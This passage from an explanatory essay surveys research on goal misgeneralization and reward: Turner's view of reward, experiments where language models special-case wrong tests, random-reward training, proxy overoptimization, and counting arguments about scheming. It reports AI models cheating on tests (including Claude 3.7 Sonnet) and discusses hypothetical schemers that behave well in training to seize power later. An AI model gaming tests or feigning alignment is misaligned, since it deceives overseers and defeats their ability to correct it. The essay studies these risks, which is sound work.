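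Turner also thinks a reward function is better understood as a schedule of reinforcement that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" than as a statement of how good each outcome is, which is how researchers often treat it. On this view, designers should ask what a given reward will strengthen in the agent they have, rather than look for a reward function that would be safe to maximize.

Turner argues that we can't conclude that training produces agents that seek reward just because it selects for high reward, since the same reasoning would support other goals too. If an agent earns a reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red one, then training selects for reaching the object and for approaching red things just as strongly as for getting high reward. This is the same argument from underspecification, with the reward signal as one more candidate goal. Similarly,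 evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that aim to do so. Some theorems do guarantee that learning ends in a policy that maximizes reward, but Turner objects that the agents they describe explore far more than any real agent could survive.

He originally claimed in the essay that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. In November 2022 he wrote that this isn't true of policy gradients in general, and in the revised version he claims only that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The correction was needed because an update strengthens whatever would make the output more likely, which may differ from what produced it. The bird classifier's weight for trees, for example, grew although trees had played no part in its answer.

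There is still a case for expecting agents to seek reward. Real rewards contain mistakes, and if a grader sometimes passes work that only looks finished, an agent that predicts the grader's verdict will score higher than one that just finishes the work. Training will tend to favour predicting the verdict once the agent has tried it. The intended goal and most proxies would lead an agent to give up reward in some possible training situation, but the goal of getting reward never would. Varied training levels can therefore rule out "go right" but not "get the reward".

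Turner's argument therefore depends less on the score than on what the agent is already inclined to do. He asked why a robot that cleans a room with blue walls would begin by thinking about reward any more than about blue walls. This is persuasive for a robot that starts with no concept of reward, but less so for a language model that has read about reinforcement learning before undergoing it. Turner acknowledged that he hadn't analysed how such pretraining affects the argument. He also accepted that training on many different tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, since reward is common to all of them.

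Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, agreed that it isn't true by definition that agents seek reward, but he later clarified that he thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely. He cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that sometimes cheated on the tests for its programs. It is unclear whether this meets Turner's definition, because the model's goal may have been to pass the tests rather than to get reward. To find out, someone would have to separate passing from reward and see which the model pursues.

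Some of the disagreement is about the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal* (2025) separates the target states that an agent acts to bring about from the success metrics that provide feedback for learning. After training, only the first still operates. A commenter on a related essay, *Models don't get reward* (2022), warned against thinking of training only as picking a high-scoring model from all the possible ones. Training also changes one particular model in small steps, so the outcome depends on where that model starts. For example, Brown and Young's agents remained attracted to blue things after the reward had moved to red ones.

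Turner thinks that the loss signals that train classifiers, like rewards, reshape a network without specifying what it ends up representing. If he is right, the difference between labels and rewards is no reason to reject the analogy between classifiers and agents. But if agents do come to seek reward, then reward is a possible goal with only a mild counterpart in classifiers. A classifier can learn to predict its labellers' mistakes instead of the true labels, but it can't act to cause more mistakes.

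### Correct answers with suspect reasoning

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) reports an experiment, proposed by Turner, that tested whether training only on correct outcomes can still teach bad behaviour. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4o-mini programming problems and test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write a special exception for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a hack.

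They first added an instruction to pass the tests even if this required special-casing. With this instruction, the model hacked 28% of the time. They then sampled ten answers per problem and filtered out the hacks, using another language model as the judge and checking many of the answers by hand. This left 146 honest solutions, each with the reasoning that preceded it. Finally, they trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions, with the instruction either kept in the prompt or removed.

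Training with the instruction in place reduced hacking, as expected. Training without it made the model hack significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind. The likely reason is that the reasoning in the training examples was often about the tests, and removing the instruction taught the model to reason this way unprompted. The reasoning mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, but the tests gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to work around this before writing the correct program.

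Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the same solutions. Hacking increased in GPT-4o and decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often before training. But every model hacked more after training without the instruction than after training with it. The effect therefore probably does not depend only on subliminal learning, in which a model passes hidden signals to copies of itself.

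The result supports the idea that a correct outcome can reinforce a bad way of reaching it, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Azarbal and colleagues used supervised training on selected answers, so every word of the reasoning was a label, the y in y − p. Those labels were perfect only when judged by the final programs. One commenter pointed out that even if training strengthens reasoning the model has written down, this doesn't show that it strengthens the hidden computation behind an answer. Other commenters asked for a version that trained on the programs alone, and some expected the effect to mostly disappear.

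Azarbal and colleagues had also compared training on honest solutions without the instruction to ordinary training on hacks, and found nearly as much hacking. A commenter objected that the ordinary training kept the instruction in the prompt, which would teach the model to hack when told to and so makes the comparison less striking. The researchers themselves tested only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think the mechanism almost certainly doesn't explain why today's leading models hack. (Rewarding actual hacks may have wider effects on a model's behaviour, which is a separate question.)

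They also note that their training problems were not underspecified relative to their test problems. Unlike the CoinRun experiment, this one moved nothing between training and testing, so it is better evidence about what a training signal reinforces than about which of two goals a model learns when both fit the same data. Reinforcement learning could have a similar effect if it rewards whole answers, because rewarding a correct result would also reinforce the reasoning that came with it. But the model would first have to reason about hacking without being prompted to.

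### Improvement from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the connection between the reward and the right answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of problems. Rewards assigned at random raised its accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

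Shao and colleagues also reported gains from other faulty rewards: 13.8 points from rewarding only the format of an answer, and 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement it produced must come from something the model could already do.

The two update rules make this more puzzling. If every plan in the earlier example were equally likely to be the labelled one, the average update would be about 0.23, −0.47 and 0.23, so random labels would weaken the plan the agent is most likely to choose. Random rewards give every plan an average advantage of zero, so the average update in the basic algorithm should also be zero.

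Shao and colleagues used GRPO, a variant that samples several answers to each question and computes advantages by comparing the rewards within that group. It also limits how far one round of training can change the probability of each word. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives the rule. With r as the word's new probability divided by its old one, GRPO maximizes the smaller of

r × advantage and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage

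where the clip function keeps r between the two limits. (The full objective also includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.)

A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to this limit, which can strengthen behaviour that was already common. If ε = 0.2 and a word has a probability of 0.9, a negative advantage stops having any effect once the probability falls below 0.72. A positive advantage would stop only above 1.08, which no probability can reach. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, but only the downward pushes can reach a limit, so on balance the word becomes more likely. For a word with a probability of 0.1, the limits are 0.08 and 0.12, and both can take effect.

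This model often solved problems by writing out code as part of its reasoning, and its answers were more accurate when it did so more. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary on the paper, reports that faulty rewards raised the share of such answers from about 65% to over 90%. Other models did not benefit in the same way, which fits the explanation that the rewards reinforced a habit that happened to be useful in this one. The team's follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, found that an irrelevant prompt could raise the same model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4% without any training. Much of what looked like learning from rewards may therefore have been a change in how the model used existing abilities.

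*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes surprising results of this kind to contamination, meaning that test problems were already in the model's earlier training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that the later training activates memorised answers, and looks for the network layers responsible. It treats a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before the later training and correctly afterwards. This could overstate the role of memory, since a model may also improve because it has begun to use a better method.

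*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examined the clipping more closely and concluded that, under random rewards, it mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. Less variety can help when the model's most common answer is good, but it can also lock in a poor one, so the paper doesn't treat this effect as a replacement for real rewards. The training problems came from none of the datasets listed as sources for Qwen2.5-Math, so the model is less likely to have seen them before, though it may still have seen the test problems.

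Whichever explanation is right, the model's accuracy doesn't measure its goal, and none of these experiments shows that a random reward gave it a new goal. They do show that training can make a model's behaviour more consistent and successful without the reward teaching it what success is. A developer who saw only the rising score could easily conclude that the model had learned to do what the reward was meant to encourage.

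## What changes when a goal steers a long sequence of actions?

An agent's actions determine which situations it faces next, so if its goal differs from the intended one in a single situation, that difference can affect everything it does afterwards.

### How far one percent goes

Suppose a classifier has learned the wrong feature, and that this feature and the right one call for different labels on 1% of inputs. The wrong feature then causes errors on at most 1% of inputs, or about one photograph in every 100. Now suppose an agent with a proxy goal acts for 100 steps and has a 1% chance of reaching a distinguishing situation at each step. If those chances are independent, the probability that it reaches at least one during the episode is

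1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The classifier is just as likely to meet at least one distinguishing input among 100 photographs, so the number of steps alone doesn't make the agent's case worse. The difference depends on how long the effect of a distinguishing situation lasts. If the agent pursues the wrong goal from the first such situation until the end of the episode, it spends an average of about 37 of its 100 steps on that goal. If it returns to the intended goal within five steps each time, the average is at most five.

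The same arithmetic helps designers during training. If 63% of training episodes contained a distinguishing situation, an agent that followed the proxy would often lose reward, and training would probably correct it. Longer episodes can also expose an agent to more varied states, as they did for Razin and colleagues' controller. An agent that works for much longer than its training episodes lasted is more worrying. If a distinguishing situation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of arising at each step, only 0.1% of 100-step training episodes contain one, which may be too few for the agent to learn from. But about 9.5% of 10,000-step tasks in the same environment contain one.

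The direction of an agent's errors matters too, because random errors mostly cancel while consistent ones add up. An agent that steps left or right at random typically ends up about 10 steps from its starting point after 100 steps, while one that always steps the same way ends up 100 steps away. Even a slight bias soon outweighs the noise. An agent that steps right 60% of the time is on average 20 steps to the right after 100 steps, give or take about 10, and 2,000 steps to the right after 10,000, give or take about 100. If a proxy goal biases an agent's actions in this way, it can do far more damage over a long task than random mistakes can.

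### When an imitator leaves the expert's path

The classic result about errors over long sequences comes from imitation learning. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. An imitator violates this assumption because its actions influence which states it meets. One mistake may take it to a state the expert never visited, where it has no recorded example to follow and may well make another mistake.

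They showed that the resulting bound on the imitator's loss grows with the square of the horizon. Roughly, an imitator has T steps on which to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. If it errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, it may therefore make up to about T²ε mistakes. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that allows 10 mistakes, whereas a classifier with the same error rate would average 0.1 over 100 photographs. (If every step after the first slip is a mistake, the exact average is about 5.)

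Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the loss often grows more slowly than this. They studied behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. Leaving out constant factors, the older analysis bounds the loss by

R × H × log|Π| / n

and theirs by

R × log|Π| / n

Here H is the horizon, R is the largest possible return, n is the number of recorded episodes and |Π| is the number of policies the imitator could learn. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = H, and the bound grows with H instead of H². If the maximum return is fixed regardless of task length, H no longer appears in the bound. The improvement comes from analysing whole episodes instead of counting mistakes step by step. An imitator that leaves the expert's path can lose at most the entire return, so it is enough to bound the chance that it leaves the path at all.

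This requires a deterministic expert whose policy the imitator can learn, an imitator that uses the same network at every step, and training with the logarithmic loss, −log of the probability the imitator gives to the expert's action. Quadratic growth returns if the imitator learns a separate rule for each step. It can also return when the expert sometimes acts at random, unless mistakes are fairly easy to recover from. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the imitator's loss didn't grow with the horizon once the researchers rescaled the rewards for length. Foster and colleagues still think that imitators probably become unstable in practice and that existing theory is too coarse to explain when.

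Both analyses concern a loss of competence. An imitator that leaves the expert's path reaches states it wasn't trained to handle, and its later mistakes needn't favour any particular outcome. Making fewer mistakes would reduce the imitator's loss, but jumping better would only get the CoinRun agent to the wall more reliably. So compounding errors in imitation are not by themselves a reason to expect proxy goals to do more harm on long tasks.

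### Optimization for an incomplete goal

A better reason is that an agent can steer towards states in which its goal and the intended one differ. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled an agent whose objective includes some of the things people care about and omits others. Their example is a recommendation system, where people value advertising revenue A, quality of engagement B, diversity of content C and community well-being D. The true value is the sum of all four, and limited attention requires that

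A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Revenue (A) and engagement (B) are easier to measure than the other two quantities, so the designers tell the system to maximize only A + B. Suppose the system starts with little revenue and engagement and plenty of the other two.

| Stage | A and B | C and D | Proxy (A + B) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
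| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first, because the system trades things people have plenty of for things they lack. Later, the same trade lowers the true value. A designer who stopped watching before that point would have seen the proxy and the true value rise together.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which this must eventually happen, whichever attributes the proxy includes. People must want more of every attribute, and increasing any attribute must use resources that the others need. The agent must keep pushing the proxy towards its highest possible value. Changing the world far enough in any direction must also lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states with a true value of at least u form a compact set, for every u.) Then for any level u, however low, the true value eventually falls to u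 or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy score among all feasible states with a true value of at least u. If an omitted attribute can still fall in that state, the agent can lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The resulting proxy score is higher than any state with a true value of at least u can reach, so an agent that keeps optimizing must reach a state with a true value below u. In the recommendation example, the decline stops at 14.1 only because lowering an attribute below zero frees no more resources under that formula.

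These assumptions are demanding. The theorem concerns an objective that designers give an agent, so it applies to a learned goal only if the agent optimizes that goal just as thoroughly. Nobody has shown this for the CoinRun agent, and its goal of "go right" ends when it reaches the wall, having missed one coin. The theorem is more relevant to a capable agent with an open-ended goal and plenty of time. An ordinary classifier has no comparable way to move its inputs towards its own errors.

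A long sequence of actions also gives people time to correct the agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates to the proxy can guarantee improvement if each new proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. In the example, the designers could switch to C and D once A and B are plentiful. This works only if the agent doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people can respond, or interfere with the updates. It also assumes that people can replace the agent's objective directly, which is harder when training has produced the goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper with other work on limiting an agent's optimization power.

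A smaller flaw in the objective can have a similar effect over a long enough horizon. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a proxy objective gives a large reward M for reaching the final goal and a small reward for a useful intermediate state. An agent that stays in the intermediate state collects an average of M/20 per step. Reaching the goal gives M, but the agent must then spend many steps elsewhere. If the whole cycle takes more than 20 steps and gives no other reward, the agent collects more by never going to the goal. With only a few steps left, it would collect more by going there.

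### Searching for answers that a predictor overrates

Predictors can show the same divergence when an optimizer searches for inputs that they score highly. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with reward models, which score a language model's answers by predicting how much human raters would like them. The team, which included D'Amour and Heller, explicitly treated the problem as one of underspecification.

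For each task and model size, the researchers trained 25 reward models by combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models agreed with the human raters 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. They then generated several summaries of each post, selected the one that a single reward model scored highest, and scored it with the other reward models.

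| Summaries to choose from | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with other pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.35 |

As the search intensifies, the choosing model increasingly overrates its winning summary relative to the other models' scores. But about three quarters of the improvement also appears in those scores, so the search mostly found summaries that are better by the other models' standards too.

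Reinforcement learning optimizes even harder. The team trained against single reward models of the smallest size and gradually weakened the usual penalty for drifting from the original language model. As the penalty weakened, the average score from a much larger reward model rose from −0.97 to −0.40, then fell to −1.78. With the set of 25 reward models of the largest size, the score kept rising, to 1.73. However, judgments from a separate language model that was not trained on the raters' comparisons showed more cases in which further optimization made the answers worse.

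Combining five reward models with different pretraining seeds helped. With the weakest penalty and the smallest models, it raised the score from −1.78 to −0.82. But all five models shared some errors. About 8% of answers in a dialogue dataset contained lists, and training raised this to roughly 50% for the combined model and three of its members. Summaries doubled in length. The models had apparently all extrapolated in the same wrong direction, so their agreement was no more reassuring than the consistency of CoinRun agents across seeds. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes later attempts to fix this, including averaging the parameters of several reward models, and notes that the problem is worst when reward models are small or have little training data.

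These experiments show how an ambiguity that barely affects held-out accuracy can matter much more once something optimizes against the predictor. They involve single answers, so they are evidence about the strength of optimization, not about long episodes. The language model was also optimizing a faulty reward rather than misgeneralizing a correct one.

### Noticing the coin and asking for help

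A long episode gives an agent more opportunities to notice that something is unfamiliar and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and the expert chose the next action whenever the first agent seemed uncertain enough.

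The team tried five measures of uncertainty based on the agent's action probabilities, such as the probability of its most likely action. With each measure, the agent did better than it did without help, even when it rarely asked. But it asked mostly after reaching the wall where the coin used to be, and seldom when it encountered the coin. This makes sense if its goal is to go right, since a coin in the middle of the level would not make such an agent uncertain.

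Anomaly detectors, which flag unusual observations, did better, especially when they examined the agent's internal representation rather than the raw image. But no method beat asking at random, which clearly outperformed the methods based on action probabilities and did about as well as the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests do well because they come earlier. An agent that asks with a probability of 5% at each step has a 92% chance of asking at least once in its first 50 steps.

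To see how much better a method could do, they trained two others directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both performed far better than the rest. The one that used the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that used only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, and tended to ask near ledges.

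They conclude that the agent's representation doesn't capture the coin at all. That may be too strong, since Langosco and colleagues' agents picked up the coin slightly more often than they would have if it were invisible. But even a weak representation of the coin might not be enough for the agent to recognise that it is in the wrong place.

An agent that takes a hundred steps has a chance to notice a problem at each one only if its network registers the relevant difference, and training may have given it no reason to. Help after a mistake is useful only if the agent can still undo the damage, which it couldn't in the version of Tree Gridworld where forests never grew back. The expert also corrected individual actions without changing the agent's goal.

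### Failures that vary from run to run

Long tasks may also make an agent's failures less consistent, which would weaken the worry about steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ from that average. The team calls variance divided by total error *error-incoherence*. A value of 0 means the model fails in the same way every time, and a value near 1 means its failures are almost entirely inconsistent. For example, if a model's programs pass a certain test in 70% of runs, the error is 0.3, the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21, so the error-incoherence is 0.7.

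They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because harder tasks take longer, they also compared long and short runs of the same task. The longer runs were substantially more incoherent, though about equally successful. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, where the trend was noisy.

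In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The networks seem to have learned to aim for the lowest point before they could reach it reliably. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal.

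The earlier example of the leaning walk helps show why this result matters. For an agent that steps right 60% of the time, variance makes up 96% of the mean squared displacement after one step but only 19% after 100, because the lean accumulates faster than the noise. If a language model's errors came from a similarly steady lean, we would expect the errors to become more coherent on longer tasks. The comparison is loose, since a step of reasoning doesn't move an answer by a fixed distance.

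The conclusion warrants caution. The researchers say their tasks involved no meaningful reward misspecification, and they worry that where the training objective differs from the intended one, the difference could dominate as models become more capable. The tasks also weren't designed to separate an intended goal from a known proxy, so they provide little evidence about how an agent with a misgeneralized goal would behave.

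Error-incoherence also doesn't measure whether an agent has a goal. A model that always fails a question may not know the answer. Conversely, a CoinRun agent that always heads for the wall might happen to touch the coin in 40% of its runs through a level. Its error-incoherence on reaching the coin would then be 0.4, although its goal never changed.

For a single pass-or-fail test, the measure is in fact equal to the pass rate p:

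p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

A model that improves from passing 10% of the time to passing 90% therefore becomes more "incoherent" on that test. This complicates comparisons between weaker and stronger models, but it doesn't explain the difference in incoherence between long and short runs, which had similar scores. However, a model may reason for longer because it is already unsure, in which case the extra length doesn't cause the incoherence. Raising the models' reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

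### Telling a wrong goal from accumulated error

Repeated runs are a useful first step in telling a wrong goal from accumulated errors, because an agent that pursues one wrong goal should tend to bring about similar outcomes. Accumulated errors could also lead to the same outcome each time, so researchers could then block the agent's usual route or push it off course. An agent pursuing a goal should find another way to the same outcome, as far as its abilities allow, whereas one whose errors have merely accumulated should usually end up somewhere else.

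Further training on the ordinary task can also help distinguish slips from a proxy goal. Greater skill should reduce failures caused by slips, but if the cause is a proxy goal, the loss should stay the same or grow in situations where the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions. If the agent has a memory, researchers could also erase its record of the episode and let it continue from the same state. If it then returned to the intended task, that would suggest that confusion had built up during the episode, while continuing to pursue the proxy would suggest a more lasting cause.

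Existing experiments each supply part of this evidence. Brown and Young's maze agents had consistent preferences between objects, but only in short episodes. Hägele and colleagues repeated longer and more varied tasks, but without a known proxy. A more decisive experiment would put the agent, early in a long task, in a situation where pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the proxy require different actions. It would then disturb the agent at different points and measure whether its later actions still converge on the proxy.

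## Do more goals than features fit the same training behaviour?

Basic CoinRun left a tie between the intended goal and an obvious proxy. Some researchers argue that capable agents face a much larger tie, among so many unintended goals that the number alone makes a bad outcome likely. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of such reasoning: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Applied to goals, it goes like this:

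1. Many goals would lead an agent to behave well in training.
2. Designers intended only a few of them.
3. We know of nothing in training that favours those few strongly enough to make up for their small number.
4. So the trained agent will probably have an unintended goal.

The same argument applies to classifiers if we replace "goal" with "feature". In both cases, developers can rule out candidates by adding examples that distinguish between them. The argument is a bigger problem for agents only if there are many goals that no such example rules out.

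### Behaving well for the sake of something else

Carlsmith (2023) argues in *Scheming AIs* that many different goals may fit the same training behaviour. He calls an AI a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within an episode. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as gold coins in the episode, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips over all time, or staples, or happiness, since collecting coins now would serve any of these goals if it helped the model gain power later. In this sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers score well, so other things equal we should expect training to produce a schemer.

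A classifier that relies on trees to recognise birds will mislabel a bird in a street, because its output follows directly from the feature. An agent's behaviour depends on both its goal and its beliefs about what will achieve that goal. If an agent trained to collect a coin wants paperclips instead, and believes that developers will alter it for missing the coin, it will go to the coin wherever they put it. Varying the training levels therefore can't distinguish this agent from one that wants coins. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when the agent believes it can safely stop cooperating.

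To do this, the agent has to understand that developers are training it and roughly how, care about what happens after the episode, and work out that performing well now serves that concern. It must also be convinced, rightly or wrongly, that its goal will survive the rest of training, that it will get a chance to act on the goal, and that the chance is worth whatever it gives up in the meantime. Nothing suggests that the CoinRun agents could do any of this.

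Hubinger makes the stronger claim that this kind of deception is the default outcome of machine learning in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), a talk transcript. He assumes training so varied that a model can do well only by fully understanding what its developers want, so simple proxies like "go right" have already failed. He then uses an analogy from Buck Shlegeris to compare three people who follow the Bible perfectly. Jesus Christ wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to find out what the Bible asks and do it. Blaise Pascal has interests of his own but is afraid of hell. There is only one way to be a Christ and several ways to be a Luther, but a Pascal can care about anything.

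Hubinger also states this in terms of description length. All three models need the same knowledge of the world and ability to plan, so they differ mainly in the goal the network has to encode. The Christ has to encode everything the developers want, and the Luther has to encode a reliable way of finding it out. The Pascal needs only some simple long-term goal, whose description doesn't get longer as the developers' task gets more complicated. If the intended goal takes 50 bits to specify and the Pascal's takes 20, and each extra bit halves a goal's prior weight, the Pascal's goal has 2³⁰ (about a billion) times the prior weight of the intended one.

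Those figures are only for illustration, and Carlsmith doubts that the real saving is large. A schemer also needs detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, or it couldn't imitate a model with those goals. So a simpler goal shrinks only the part of the network that selects a concept as the goal. The schemer also has to do extra reasoning to work out that good behaviour serves a goal such as making paperclips, and Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal. Hubinger agrees that deceptive models are at a disadvantage on speed.

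Once a schemer behaves well whatever it wants, the content of its goal no longer affects its score. Hubinger concludes that the goal will then stay fixed, apart from the effects of regularization, because changing it would not improve the score. Carlsmith reports an objection from Katja Grace that the goal may drift, because keeping it the same would not improve the score either. Drift would be a further problem for the schemer, since an agent that wants paperclips but expects to end up wanting staples has less reason to behave well during training.

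Nobody has measured how many such goals there are or how much weight training gives them, and estimates differ widely. Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human level, understands its situation, and has had standard training on long real-world tasks. Wheaton argues for a figure below 1% in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. The estimates don't all assume the same kind of system, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

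### Networks that should have memorized

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that neural networks in general will overfit. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to get new examples right, whereas a network that overfits can do almost anything on them. By this reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit, so training should be expected to find one.

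Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 possible tables that assign a sum to every pair. The training set contained 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 tables get all of those right, and one drawn at random from these would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of answering each unseen problem correctly. But trained networks do generalize to unseen problems. Wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones, even though they can represent more of the tables that get unseen problems wrong.

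Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data. By rewarding a network for failing on a separate set of examples, the team produced classifiers with nearly perfect training accuracy that did about as well as guessing on new data. Their weights were often close to those of the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5% on new data.

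Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give all possible outcomes equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. Its answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Schemers get nearly all the probability if we count wanting paperclips and wanting staples as separate outcomes, but a quarter if we count Carlsmith's four kinds of model (those with the intended goal, those with a close proxy, those that want reward, and schemers).

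Carlsmith had already seen this difficulty. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we don't know which food Bob prefers, we can't infer much about where he ate from the number of restaurants. Carlsmith therefore relies on a version of the argument he calls "hazy": there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope reply that there also seemed to be many ways to overfit. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

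### Counting programs instead of functions

Several commenters on the essay, including Hubinger, replied that the addition example counts tables of answers when it should count settings of a network's weights. Training adjusts the weights, and many settings produce the same table. Simple functions correspond to more settings than complicated ones.

A rough calculation with computer programs shows how much difference this makes. Storing the 992 training answers takes about 14,200 bits, at 14.3 bits each. Suppose every program has 20,000 bits of space, a program that adds uses 1,000 of them, and the unused bits can be anything. There are then 2^19,000 ways to write the adding program but only about 2^5,800 ways to write the stored answers, and fewer still if a program that stores them also does something complicated on unseen problems. Counting programs therefore leads us to expect that the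 network will learn to add.

There is some evidence that real networks behave like programs with spare bits. Carlsmith and Hubinger both cite work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared how likely gradient descent is to find a given function with how likely random weights are to produce it, counting only weights that fit the data. The two probabilities were fairly similar, and random weights favour simple functions.

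So Belrose and Pope have refuted a uniform count of functions, but not a count that weights each possibility by inductive bias. One commenter asked what counting adds once the possibilities are weighted, since a single simple goal may outweigh a trillion complicated ones. Someone who expects schemers then has to show that their *total* weight is larger than that of non-schemers, and pointing out that schemers could want paperclips, staples or happiness doesn't show that. Hubinger tries to show it by comparing description lengths, but his comparison treats a network as a world model, a planner and a goal that could be swapped for another. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce this arrangement, because keeping a planner general enough to serve any goal takes a lot of resources. They also point out that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input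 changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed.

In the overfitting example, getting from 992 sums to other sums is generalization to held-out data, which D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers and the CoinRun agent were also good at. Whatever prevents overfitting needn't favour the intended goal in a situation where the possible goals lead to different behaviour. Belrose and Pope cite research by John Miller and colleagues in which training performance predicted test performance well even when the test data looked fairly different. But even with that general trend across models, models that score the same can differ greatly.

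Another exchange in the comments concerned CoinRun itself, where placing the coin randomly in a few percent of levels was enough to make agents pursue it much more often, although astronomically many odd goals would also have fitted those levels. This is good evidence that the mere number of odd proxies matters little. The reply was that a schemer would have passed those levels whatever it wanted, but that CoinRun agents can't scheme. That seems right, so we can't learn from experiments with such simple agents how much weight schemers would get.

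### Does it matter if goals are only descriptions?

Belrose and Pope also deny that there are goals to count. On their view, an agent learns habits that suit particular contexts, and its "goal" is a summary of those habits that an observer may or may not find useful. They compare the worry about goals to an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor about frogs. In a pond where the small black dots are nearly always flies, a frog that aims at flies and one that aims at black dots eat equally well, so natural selection can't favour either one. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think it shows that there was never a precise aim to select, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that act appropriately in situations they are likely to meet.

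This undermines the picture of a slot that training fills with a random goal. But if someone flicks a black pellet past the frog, the frog will either snap at it or not, and the earlier flies don't determine which. This ambiguity about behaviour remains even if we stop talking about goals. The ambiguity is harmless if pellets are rare and don't hurt frogs. How harmless it is in an agent depends on where people use the agent.

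### Rewards that differ without consequence

Counting goals can also exaggerate the problem because some goals differ only on paper. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a large family of changes to a reward function that never change which policies are best. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then, for every move from state s to state s′, add to the reward

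F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

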